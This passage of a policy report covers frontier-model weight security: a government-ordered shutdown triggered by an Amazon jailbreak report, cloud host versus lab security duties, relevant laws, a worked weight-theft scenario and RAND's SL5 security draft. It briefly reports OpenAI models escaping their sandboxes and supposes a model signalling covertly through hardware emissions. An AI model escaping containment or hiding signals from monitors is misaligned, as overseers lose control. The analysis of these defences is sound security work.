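| The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June | Anthropic and a US official | Confirmed |
| Amazon researchers wrote a report on a jailbreak | Unnamed sources; an outside expert who read the report discussed it by name | Strong, though Amazon has not confirmed it |
| Amazon told Anthropic first | Herrera and Nolan | Reported |
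| Jassy raised the matter with Bessent on 11 June | Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon | Reported |
| At least five other companies also called officials | Axios' unnamed sources | Reported |
| Amazon wanted the models taken down | Nobody with direct knowledge | Speculation |

Amazon's warning was probably the trigger, but the government had other reasons to act. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had allowed about 50 more organisations to use Mythos.

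Analysts disagreed about Amazon's motives. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), David Linthicum, a cloud industry analyst, said that Amazon would often see Anthropic as an enemy because it sells competing models. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group thought Amazon had little to lose if the leading lab stumbled. But according to Roytburg, Anthropic had brought in more than half of Amazon's record profit the previous quarter, so Amazon had a lot to lose. If Amazon did tell Anthropic first, that also fits poorly with a plan to hurt it. A company with no stake in the matter might have done the same if it had found a worrying flaw.

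None of these accounts suggests that Amazon used its position as a host. Its researchers could have found the jailbreak as ordinary users of a public model, and Amazon didn't withdraw any computing capacity. Amazon's size and government contacts probably mattered more than its role as host. Even so, a lab like Anthropic, which needs its host's chips, can't easily punish that host for such a call.

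More providers would not have helped Anthropic, since the order applied to the models wherever they ran. The government also gave much less notice than SpaceX would have to give. According to Axios, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. They sent the formal order that evening, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic announced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

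### Is a second provider a real substitute?

Customers usually deal with outages and withdrawals by using a second provider, which works for some of them. Switching is harder for a frontier lab than for a company like Notion, which used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models that many other companies also host.

The same model can behave differently on different chips. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults. One was a bad setting on TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In another, a flaw in the software that translates the model's calculations for TPUs sometimes made Claude drop the most likely next word. These faults took weeks to resolve on chips that Anthropic already knew well, so a lab that had to move to unfamiliar chips in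 90 days should expect worse problems.

Anthropic's scheduling software now covers AMD's chips as well as Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so the company is better prepared than most labs to move its work. Moving a half-finished training run is still much harder than moving a finished model. The lab has usually tuned the run for one type of chip, a particular group size and a particular network between the chips. Other hardware would round numbers slightly differently, so the engineers would have to check that the model was still learning properly. A lab would probably finish the run where it started if it could, and move the next one.

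The two providers may also share a weakness. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, parts of Cloudflare, a separate company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed for about two and a half hours because one of its storage systems relied on Google's cloud. A lab that used Cloudflare as a backup for Google Cloud would have lost both at once. A lab can ask its providers about such dependencies, but they may not know all of them.

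Data is harder to move than weights, mostly for legal and commercial reasons. Some customers require a lab to keep their data in a particular country, so the lab can't use spare chips elsewhere to handle their requests. Others buy Claude through Amazon's cloud, where they already have accounts, access rules and spending commitments. Anthropic may have room for them at Google, but each customer would have to approve the change and set it up. The version of Claude in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds would be the hardest to move, because a replacement site would first need government approval to handle classified data.

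## Who is responsible for securing a model on rented machines?

When a breach exposes a lab's model weights, the lab and the cloud provider that stored them have to work out which company failed. They would normally start from the provider's shared responsibility model, a published list of which security tasks belong to the provider and which to the customer. AWS and Microsoft assign patching and account security fairly clearly, but their lists are much less useful for deciding who investigates a breach, how soon one company must warn the other, or who pays for the loss.

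### Dividing the work

According to Microsoft, a company that builds its own models on Azure's machines manages the security of those models, its data and its applications. AWS follows the same principle. AWS and its customers each train their own staff, and customers rely entirely on AWS for physical security.

The table applies this division to six tasks. "Customer" means a business that uses a finished model. The bare metal column also reflects Oracle's and CoreWeave's practices. AWS's and Microsoft's lists don't cover the last two tasks, so those rows show the usual division, inferred from what each party can see.

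| Task | Managed model service run by the host | Virtual machines | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Host patches the machines; lab supplies new versions of the model and its software | Host patches the hypervisor and everything below it; lab patches the rest | Host patches most firmware; lab patches the operating system and above, unless it uses the host's image |
| Encryption keys | Host's service can decrypt the weights | Lab chooses between the host's key service and its own | As for virtual machines |
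| Accounts | Host runs the account that holds the weights; customer controls its own users | Lab controls its users and their permissions; host controls its own staff | As for virtual machines, though labs often limit the host to read-only access |
| Logs | Host logs the service; customer can record its own prompts and answers | Lab logs its systems and accounts; host logs the hypervisor and hardware | Lab logs its systems; host logs the network, management systems and building |
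| Investigation | Mostly the host | Each company investigates its own layers | Each company investigates its own layers |
| Notification | Depends on contracts and law | Depends on contracts and law | Depends on contracts and law |

The division of logs matters most after a breach, because each company has only part of the evidence. An intruder who signs in with a lab's stolen password leaves traces in the lab's account records, but one who comes in through the host's management systems may leave traces only in the host's records, which the lab normally can't open. In that case, the lab may not even know there is something to investigate.

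A lab can check the host's share of the security work only indirectly. AWS, for example, gives customers documentation about its controls and compliance to use in their own evaluations. An outside auditor's certificate is reasonable evidence that a host has a process for installing patches, but weak evidence that a particular server received last week's patch.

### When the host sells the lab's model

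According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Amazon Bedrock team owns and runs the accounts that hold labs' model weights on Bedrock, and the labs have no access to them. After a lab delivers a model, AWS copies the lab's software for running and training it into one of these "Model Deployment Accounts". There is one for each lab in each region where Bedrock operates.

This arrangement protects customers from the lab, which can't read their prompts or the model's answers. But the lab can't read Bedrock's logs either, so it can't check for itself whether anyone has accessed the account that holds its weights. It has to rely on AWS's internal controls and whatever AWS agrees to report.

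AI labs themselves run some of the models that customers buy through cloud providers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a separate product that Anthropic runs and customers also buy through their AWS accounts. AWS handles sign-in and billing. In Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, but Anthropic runs Claude.

| Product | Who runs the model | Who may review customers' content |
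|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for the models where Anthropic requires it |
| OpenAI's closed models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's automated systems |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic, under its own data terms |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Customers who buy Claude through AWS could easily be wrong about which organisation holds their prompts, because this can differ between two customers who get the same kind of bill. Anthropic tells organisations to use Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

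Foundry also offers two versions of Claude, one on Azure's machines and one on "Anthropic infrastructure", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The version on Azure's machines includes only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Foundry customers who want Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, have to use the other version. That would keep the most valuable weights out of Microsoft's sales platform, though Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason. "Anthropic infrastructure" may include machines that Anthropic doesn't own. Claude Platform on AWS, for example, uses AWS's machines, and Anthropic describes it as running on "Anthropic-managed infrastructure".

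A lab that runs its own model on a host's machines keeps control of the accounts, the logs and potentially the keys. Having the host run the model best protects customers' prompts from the lab, but the lab gives up that control and so has less protection for its weights.

### Who can read the prompts?

Someone also has to check whether customers are misusing a model, and that usually means keeping some of what they type. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the exceptions this requires to Bedrock's no-access design. For OpenAI's closed models, if AWS's automated filters flag traffic, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and checks it automatically.

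For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the filters flag. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Anthropic requires this human review and that customers must agree to it before they can use either model. AWS doesn't share the content with Anthropic. AWS doesn't keep prompts under these rules for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer has chosen.

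Anthropic therefore requires monitoring for misuse, and AWS carries it out. If a customer used Fable 5 on Bedrock to prepare an attack, AWS would have the evidence, and Anthropic would learn of it only if AWS passed on a warning. A lab that sells through several hosts may miss a pattern that is visible only when data from all of them is combined.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models. OpenAI can't see Foundry customers' prompts. Authorised Microsoft employees can read flagged content, but only from secured workstations, and a team manager must approve each access request. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees must be located there. Some customers can get approval to opt out of human review.

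Banks and other regulated companies often don't want the lab or the host to read their prompts, so Anthropic has created a programme for them called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can keep the records used to detect misuse in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. A bank that joins therefore takes on part of the work of investigating misuse. This suits an honest bank with a good security team, but the alerts would be much less useful if the person misusing the model also controlled the bank's response.

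### What labs promise about their hosts

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the EU. It lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people as protections for unreleased weights. It covers the host in one sentence, which states that access controls and inspections protect the physical security of "hosting infrastructure". It doesn't name a cloud provider or specify who carries out the inspections.

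The framework also covers insiders. OpenAI screens and trains "personnel", which it defines as employees and contractors. It is unclear whether a host's technicians count as contractors, and Anthropic's critics disputed much the same point about its policy. OpenAI has its controls audited under several recognised standards, but those audits cover OpenAI's own security programme, not how Oracle or Microsoft controls entry to server halls.

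Anthropic has promised to maintain ASL-3 protections that include limits on how fast data can leave its systems, two-person approval for sensitive actions, and controls on the software that staff can install. A lab can require two approvals on any machine where it controls the accounts. Limiting the flow of data is harder because the cloud provider runs the network switches. The lab must either ask the provider to enforce the limit or enforce it in its own software, which an intruder who controls the server might bypass.

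For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, though this recommendation is non-binding. The company sets out its legal commitments in a separate document, which covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents, according to *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

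The most detailed comparison of such promises is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). It scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

Two companies that own clouds scored highest on security measures, Amazon with 74% and Microsoft with 49%. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%, Meta scored 10%, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored zero. Amazon's framework had nearly three pages on security and named specific encryption standards, while xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

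Stelling and colleagues scored what each company had written down, so a company with good security and a vague document would score badly. A long-established cloud provider has plenty of security documentation to draw on. xAI's parent, SpaceX, now hosts Claude, but xAI's score covers its plans for its own models, not SpaceX's data centres. Some scores are out of date because Anthropic has replaced its policy and OpenAI has added its new framework.

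The finding on outside checks is more worrying. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to verify that their security was adequate, and each scored just 25% for it. Anthropic's planned audits were not mandatory, and OpenAI required them for one level of capability but gave no detail for the next. Without such checks, it is hard to tell whether a company keeps its written promises. OpenAI stated in its 2026 framework that models run in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections, but within two months its models had escaped their sandboxes.

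### What the law requires

No law described here sets a specific security standard for a company that hosts another company's frontier model. California and the EU place the duties specific to AI models on the developer. A separate EU law covers cloud providers, but it treats model weights like any other customer data.

| Law or code | Whom it binds | Main duties that affect weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
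| California's SB 53 | Large labs | Publish and follow a framework that covers security for unreleased weights; report certain incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Labs whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure; report serious incidents | These duties have applied since August 2025, and fines have been possible since August 2026 |
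| EU Code of Practice | Labs that sign it | Detailed security measures; report a theft of weights within five days | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Hosts, and labs only if they also sell a service it covers | General security measures; warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident | In force through national laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Mainly labs | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for some harm to third parties | A discussion draft in the US Congress, not law |

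SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", which covers a cloud provider's staff whether or not they count as insiders. But the law lets each developer choose its own security measures.

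A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53's rule on theft only if it results in death or injury. A lab that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt may therefore have nothing to report under that rule, even though the stolen model could cause harm later. A lab has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026. The fine is unlikely to change a large lab's behaviour, but an official finding that the lab had broken its public promises might.

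The EU AI Act is stronger on paper. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. OpenAI says its Irish subsidiary is the provider of its most capable models in the EU. A cloud company that sells a model under the lab's name doesn't normally become the provider. The Act requires the provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its "physical infrastructure", so a lab is responsible to the European Commission for the security of buildings it doesn't own. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

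The Code of Practice gives labs one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories agree to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, to restrict physical access to data centres and inspect the sites, and to use confidential computing where appropriate. OpenAI's promise of access controls and inspections closely follows this wording, but its non-exhaustive list of measures doesn't mention confidential computing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, but the AI Act still applies to it.

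Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models as well as host them. SB 53 and the AI Act cover the models they make, and signing the Code commits them to protect those models. These obligations don't make Amazon legally responsible for Claude's weights in the way that Anthropic is.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers cloud and data centre companies that serve the EU and requires them to manage security risks, including risks from their own suppliers. These companies must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The EU's detailed rules treat a suspected malicious breach of confidentiality at a cloud provider as significant.

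The duty to warn customers is weaker. A host has to tell them, where appropriate, about incidents likely to disrupt the service they receive. Copying a file doesn't disrupt the service, so a host could argue that this duty doesn't cover a theft of weights. EU privacy law would more clearly require a warning if the thief had taken customers' prompts, because a company that processes personal data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay. That rule may not cover stolen weights, which don't clearly count as personal data.

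In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would go further than SB 53. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in December 2026 that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and that most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Its main duties would fall on developers, so it would probably leave the division of work between lab and host largely unchanged.

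### A late patch and a broad credential

To see how these rules fit together, suppose a frontier lab that has signed the Code of Practice rents a bare-metal cluster in Ireland from a host that manages some of the software.

1. On 1 March, a software company publishes a fix for a serious flaw in a program on the host's management servers. The host installs fixes once a month and has not yet installed this one.
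2. On 20 March, an intruder uses the flaw to enter a management server and finds a credential that belongs to the lab. The lab had given it to the host's monitoring system so that the system could read performance records. By mistake, it also gives access to the lab's checkpoints and the keys to decrypt them.
3. On 22 March, the intruder copies a checkpoint of an unreleased model.
4. On 30 March, the host discovers the intrusion.
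5. On 8 April, after an internal investigation, the host tells the lab.

Either company could have prevented the theft. If the host had installed the fix, the intruder would not have found the credential. If the lab had limited the credential to performance records, the intruder would have learned something about the lab's work but could not have copied the model.

Some of the duties are clear. The host had to patch its own management software, and the lab had to set the credential's permissions correctly. NIS2 required the host to send the Irish authorities an early warning by 31 March. The Code required the lab to report the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, so the deadline was 13 April if the lab recognised the theft as soon as the host called. The AI Act makes the lab responsible for the cluster's security even though the host was late with the patch. The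 lab may also have broken its own published framework. SB 53 probably didn't require an incident report, because nobody was hurt.

The regulators could therefore receive the lab's report 22 days after the theft without anyone missing a fixed deadline. The host took nine days to tell the lab, which is the longest delay that the law doesn't clearly limit.

Much of the rest would depend on the contract between the two companies:

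- How quickly must the host install a serious fix? AWS's model makes the provider responsible for patching but sets no deadline.
- Does the host have to warn the lab about a suspected intrusion, or only a confirmed one?
- Can the lab see the management server's logs, or send its own investigators? Without them, it may not be able to tell whether the intruder took one checkpoint or twenty.
- Who pays, and is there a limit?

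Labs rarely publish these terms. Cloud companies' standard terms commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, but a lab that signs a contract worth tens of billions of dollars can negotiate its own terms. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under their first agreement, so if that agreement had such a cap, it would be about $15 billion. That would cover Anthropic's research computing for about nine months at the rate of early 2026. A smaller lab that had paid its host far less than it spent developing its model might recover almost none of the development cost.

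The lab would also have trouble proving how much of the loss was the host's fault. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that an intruder gets in before the host patches, and an independent 20% chance that the credential they find gives too much access. The yearly risk of theft is then 2%. Halving either number cuts the risk to 1%, so each company can truthfully say that the other could have halved the risk by being more careful. If the contract makes the lab bear the whole loss, the host has little financial reason to patch faster, apart from protecting its reputation and future business, even if faster patching would be the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

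The same theft in Texas would trigger fewer reports to governments. NIS2 would probably not apply to an American cluster used by an American lab. The lab's EU duties would still apply if it sold the model in the EU, though it is less certain that they would apply to a model it had not yet released. The host's duty to warn the lab would depend even more on the contract.

### Should hosts have more legal duties?

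Only the host can do some of the security work. A lab can't guard the host's buildings, patch the host's management servers or read the host's logs. A few hosts also serve most frontier labs, so one rule for hosts could protect many models.

Contracts can help secure models on rented machines. A lab that has to meet the Code of Practice can insist on inspections and prompt warnings when it signs with a host. But labs are short of chips, and one that needs a cluster this year may accept weak terms. Most of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested installed updates monthly or less often, which suggests that customers have not managed to impose faster patching across the market. Also, if a stolen model helps someone carry out an attack, most of the victims will have had no part in negotiating the contract.

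The main argument against making the host responsible as well is that the lab knows what it is protecting, while the host may not know which of its servers hold an unreleased model. The lab may prefer it that way, especially if the host makes competing models. If the lab identified those servers so that the host could apply special rules to them, more people would have a reason to look there. Giving two companies responsibility for the same risk could also lead each to rely on the other. SB 53 and the AI Act avoid some of that problem by making the lab responsible however many suppliers it has.

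New duties would also cost the smallest hosts the most. If only hyperscalers could afford to comply, labs would have fewer hosts to choose from and would depend more on companies that compete with them. Supporters could reply that a neocloud that can't install an urgent patch within a week shouldn't hold frontier weights. That seems right when the host holds the most dangerous models, but much less so when it serves a start-up training a small one, so any rule would need a threshold.

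California considered duties for hosts in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required companies that ran very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work promptly. The governor objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, so the veto is weak evidence against duties for hosts in general. But the duties were meant to stop dangerous customers, and a host's power to shut down a lab's work at short notice would itself be a target for attackers.

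Some duties would still leave the host unable to see what its tenants are running. These include deadlines for urgent patches, a time limit for warning an affected lab and a requirement to preserve logs. In the made-up case, a 72-hour limit would have brought the warning forward from 8 April to 2 April. The thief would still have had the checkpoint, but the lab could have cancelled the credential and started looking for other losses six days sooner. A duty to monitor tenants for dangerous work, however, would require the host to have some of the access that confidential computing is meant to take away.

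## Could rented data centres withstand the most capable states?

A state that wants a frontier model can combine many of the methods described so far. It can bribe a provider's technician, break into the management systems and tamper with equipment before delivery, and it can wait years for an opening. Few commercial data centres could resist that. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the AI data centres that Western companies are now building aren't on track to be secure against advanced state attackers either.

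### RAND's five levels

Labs and governments mostly discuss this problem using a scale from RAND (2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to seizing the building by military force. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last.

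| Level | What it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run over 100 a year | Four |
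| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Eight |

The top level, SL5, is defined more tentatively than the other four. A system at the lower levels "can likely" stop its attackers, while for an SL5 system it is enough that someone could "plausibly" claim this.

Renting helps a lab reach SL1, the lowest level on this scale. RAND lists cloud providers' data centres among the protections at that level, and notes that an organisation gains a good deal of security just by using a modern provider. At SL4, however, a lab can no longer rely on ordinary hardware or on software alone for its most critical protections, and the data centre itself may have to change.

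In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that this would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely on the two lowest levels but hardly at all on the highest. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### What the SL5 draft requires

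The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues wrote for it in March 2026 therefore covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

The attacker they have in mind is equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. These people work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can also use access and infrastructure their state has built over decades. Anthropic spent about $1 billion on compute every three weeks in the first half of 2026, so even this operation would cost far less than developing a frontier model.

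The draft is mainly for a lab whose models are close to doing all of its research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Each lab decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need this protection and can keep running the rest on ordinary machines.

A protected model is kept on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network can link several sites, including an office where researchers work. All traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose it.

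The weights stay in weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas inside this network. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no cable may connect two enclaves directly. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave; they have to develop it elsewhere, then get it tested and signed. This would slow down anyone who works by trying an idea, looking at the result and adjusting the code.

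All the equipment sits in rooms built to the US intelligence agencies' standard for handling secret material. The rooms have interlocking doors that control entry and shielding that keeps radio signals from leaking out. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, and windows are allowed only where safety rules require them. The racks that run a protected model need their own shielding, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying the electromagnetic signals its hardware gives off.

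Only people with the highest of five staff clearances may enter these rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The lab rechecks their backgrounds every 13 months and restricts what they can do after they leave. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

The chips have to protect a model even if the server around them is compromised. To do this, they must control access to their own memory, encrypt traffic to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. The draft also covers attacks that arrange harmless, approved operations in a sequence that leaks data. One remedy is for the chip to accept only approved sequences. A lab can't add most of these features after delivery, so it has to persuade the chipmaker years in advance to include them.

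Suppliers have to meet similar demands and pass them on to their own suppliers. The lab inspects important components and keeps a list of who made them. Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as another supply that an enemy could tamper with. New data therefore stays in a separate area until automated checks clear it, and people review whatever those checks flag. They admit that the best available checks would not catch a sophisticated attacker.

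### How long would it take to send out a model?

Hardware at the edge of each weight enclave limits egress, the flow of data out of it. This is meant to make copying the weights too slow to be useful, even if an attacker has taken over the software without being noticed.

Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would send it in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A connection that carries 1 megabit (a million bits) per second would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. These sizes and speeds are only illustrative, because the draft doesn't set a limit.

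| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one byte per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Whole model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Source code | 100 megabytes | Under a second | 13 minutes |

The slower limit still allows a lot of text. If a token takes about four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 600 copies of a model that each write 50 tokens a second. A lab that wanted tens of thousands of copies doing research would need a higher limit or less output. To reduce output, it could discard the model's written reasoning before it leaves the enclave, or send out only a plan for each experiment and have a weaker model outside run it.

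RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the figures above, both groups could be right about different labs, because a limit's effects depend on how much output the lab needs.

The traffic limit is much more effective when combined with monitoring. An attacker prepared to spend years on the operation might accept a wait of 185 days, although a slow theft gives the defenders longer to notice. If monitoring forces the thief to hide in a tenth of the permitted traffic, copying the model takes about five years, by which time it would be badly out of date.

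Compression weakens the protection, as the table shows, and a thief may accept a greater loss of quality than the lab would. A thief with only most of the model might also be able to repair it with further training, for much less than it would cost to start again. Having several enclaves also helps a thief who gets into all of them. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send 1 megabit per second, the thief can take a different tenth from each and finish in under 19 days.

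A person can also carry the data out on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold 2 terabytes and is unaffected by any network limit. The guards, escorts and two-person rule have to prevent this while still letting authorised couriers carry drives in and out, because the draft requires encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the network limit. A thief who stole one of these encrypted drives should also need its key to read the data.

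Even so, model weights are easier to defend than most secrets because they are so large. As IAPS points out, nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation. But RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the ideas behind a model. Someone could also use a model's answers to train an imitation, so the draft treats both research and outputs as needing protection.

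### Where the draft conflicts with current practice

Labs spread their work over many sites because no single provider or location has enough chips. If one training run spans two sites, each site has to send the other its updates to the model. Ordinary training methods can require this every few seconds. For a model with two trillion parameters, a full update at two bytes per parameter is 4 terabytes, which would take about a year to send at 1 megabit per second.

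Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a lab might exchange updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives, but they call this speculative and accept that training across sites may not be feasible. They don't know whether anyone can secure a fast long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, a lab would have to keep each of its most sensitive training runs at a single site. That would favour very large campuses like the one OpenAI is leasing in Ohio.

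The draft conflicts even more directly with selling a model to the public. A network with no outside connections can't answer requests from customers, and a lab that served the model from many regions would need an enclave in each. A lab could sell a weaker model on ordinary clouds and keep its strongest one inside an enclave. This is more plausible because research already takes most of Anthropic's computing budget. But customers pay for that research, and some of them would presumably leave for a competitor that sold its best model.

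RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a possible compromise, a site that only runs finished models at SL5. The site would use data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as designed. RAND now thinks such a site could be built with proven technology, two years after it called SL5 impossible. But the design allows little connectivity, keeps the software fixed and restricts physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. Those uses have little in common with the work of a lab that updates its model every few weeks and sells it to millions of people.

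Ordinary repairs create a third conflict. If failures were as frequent per chip as in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour. Many interruptions need only a restart, but some need a technician. Under the draft, that technician must hold the highest clearance or have a cleared escort throughout. A provider that moves its technicians between sites and calls in the manufacturer's engineers for difficult faults would have to replace much of that system with a small, permanent team.

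### Three places to put a weight enclave

The draft would let a lab use a dedicated area inside a hyperscaler's data centre, a site that a partner builds for it, or a site of its own, as long as all the equipment and people meet the same requirements.

| | Dedicated area in a hyperscaler | Site built by a partner | Lab-owned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the building | Hyperscaler, and it may already be finished | Partner, to the lab's specification | Lab |
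| Who works near the weights | Mostly the hyperscaler's staff | Partner's staff, lab's staff or both | Lab's staff and contractors |
| Main advantage | Experience of protecting government secrets | Lab can specify the security before construction | No host whose executives could order a theft |
| Main disadvantage | Host may compete with the lab | Partner may have little experience of state attackers | Lab has to learn or hire every skill |

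Hyperscalers have the most relevant experience. RAND's SL5 measures include protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, and AWS already runs a Top Secret cloud, where the US government uses Claude. Government contractors can also get things that other companies can't, including encryption devices the National Security Agency has certified for secret material. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough for SL5 and suggest classified contracts as one way to get the government's help. Amazon and Google also design AI chips, so they can build in security features that a lab would have to request from a supplier.

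Experience hasn't always protected cloud providers, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023 showed. An isolated enclave would at least reject login tokens from the provider's public cloud. The harder problem is that a hyperscaler may compete with the lab, and its staff could fill both roles required by the two-person rule. It could then still organise a theft, though it would have to involve people it had chosen for their reliability and watched closely.

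Building a new site with a partner lets the lab include shielding, secure rooms and separate networks in the plans. IAPS argues that this is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and that some features can only be built in from the start. Labs have a good opportunity to do this now because they are committing to so much construction. OpenAI's Ohio campus, for example, will be under construction for years, so OpenAI could still prepare the later buildings for SL5. But the partners that build fastest aren't necessarily the best at security, and the faults that SemiAnalysis found at neoclouds involved far more basic protections than those in the SL5 draft.

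Owning the site removes the host's executives and staff from the list of people who could take the weights, but not the chipmaker, the builders or the lab's own employees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, and found that the standard security rulebooks weren't written for them. Few companies make the important hardware, so even an owner has limited power to demand changes. The systems that manage the servers are a particular danger, because an attacker who takes them over can spread through the whole cluster. A lab that owned its site would have to defend those systems itself.

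A lab that mainly fears a foreign state should value experience highly, which favours a hyperscaler with classified sites, while one that mainly fears its host should value control. The two dangers overlap, because a state could recruit someone who works for the host.

A mixed arrangement is probably the most realistic for the next few years. An experienced provider could build the site and maintain the power, cooling and outer security, while the lab held the encryption keys and employed the cleared staff inside the enclave. The provider's technicians would enter only under escort, so they would no longer have routine, unsupervised access to running machines. The provider could still cut the power or tamper with equipment before installation. The lab would need perhaps dozens of trusted custodians (a guess) instead of a whole data centre company. The draft mostly addresses a single "organization",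 so a lab and its provider would have to agree in their contract who does what.

None of these choices would protect a data centre from a missile. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The attacks caused regional outages. Keeping a model in one enclave makes it harder to steal but easier to destroy, so a lab would want a second enclave elsewhere, with its own guards and cleared staff. In the United States, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centres, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

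### Has anyone committed to SL5?

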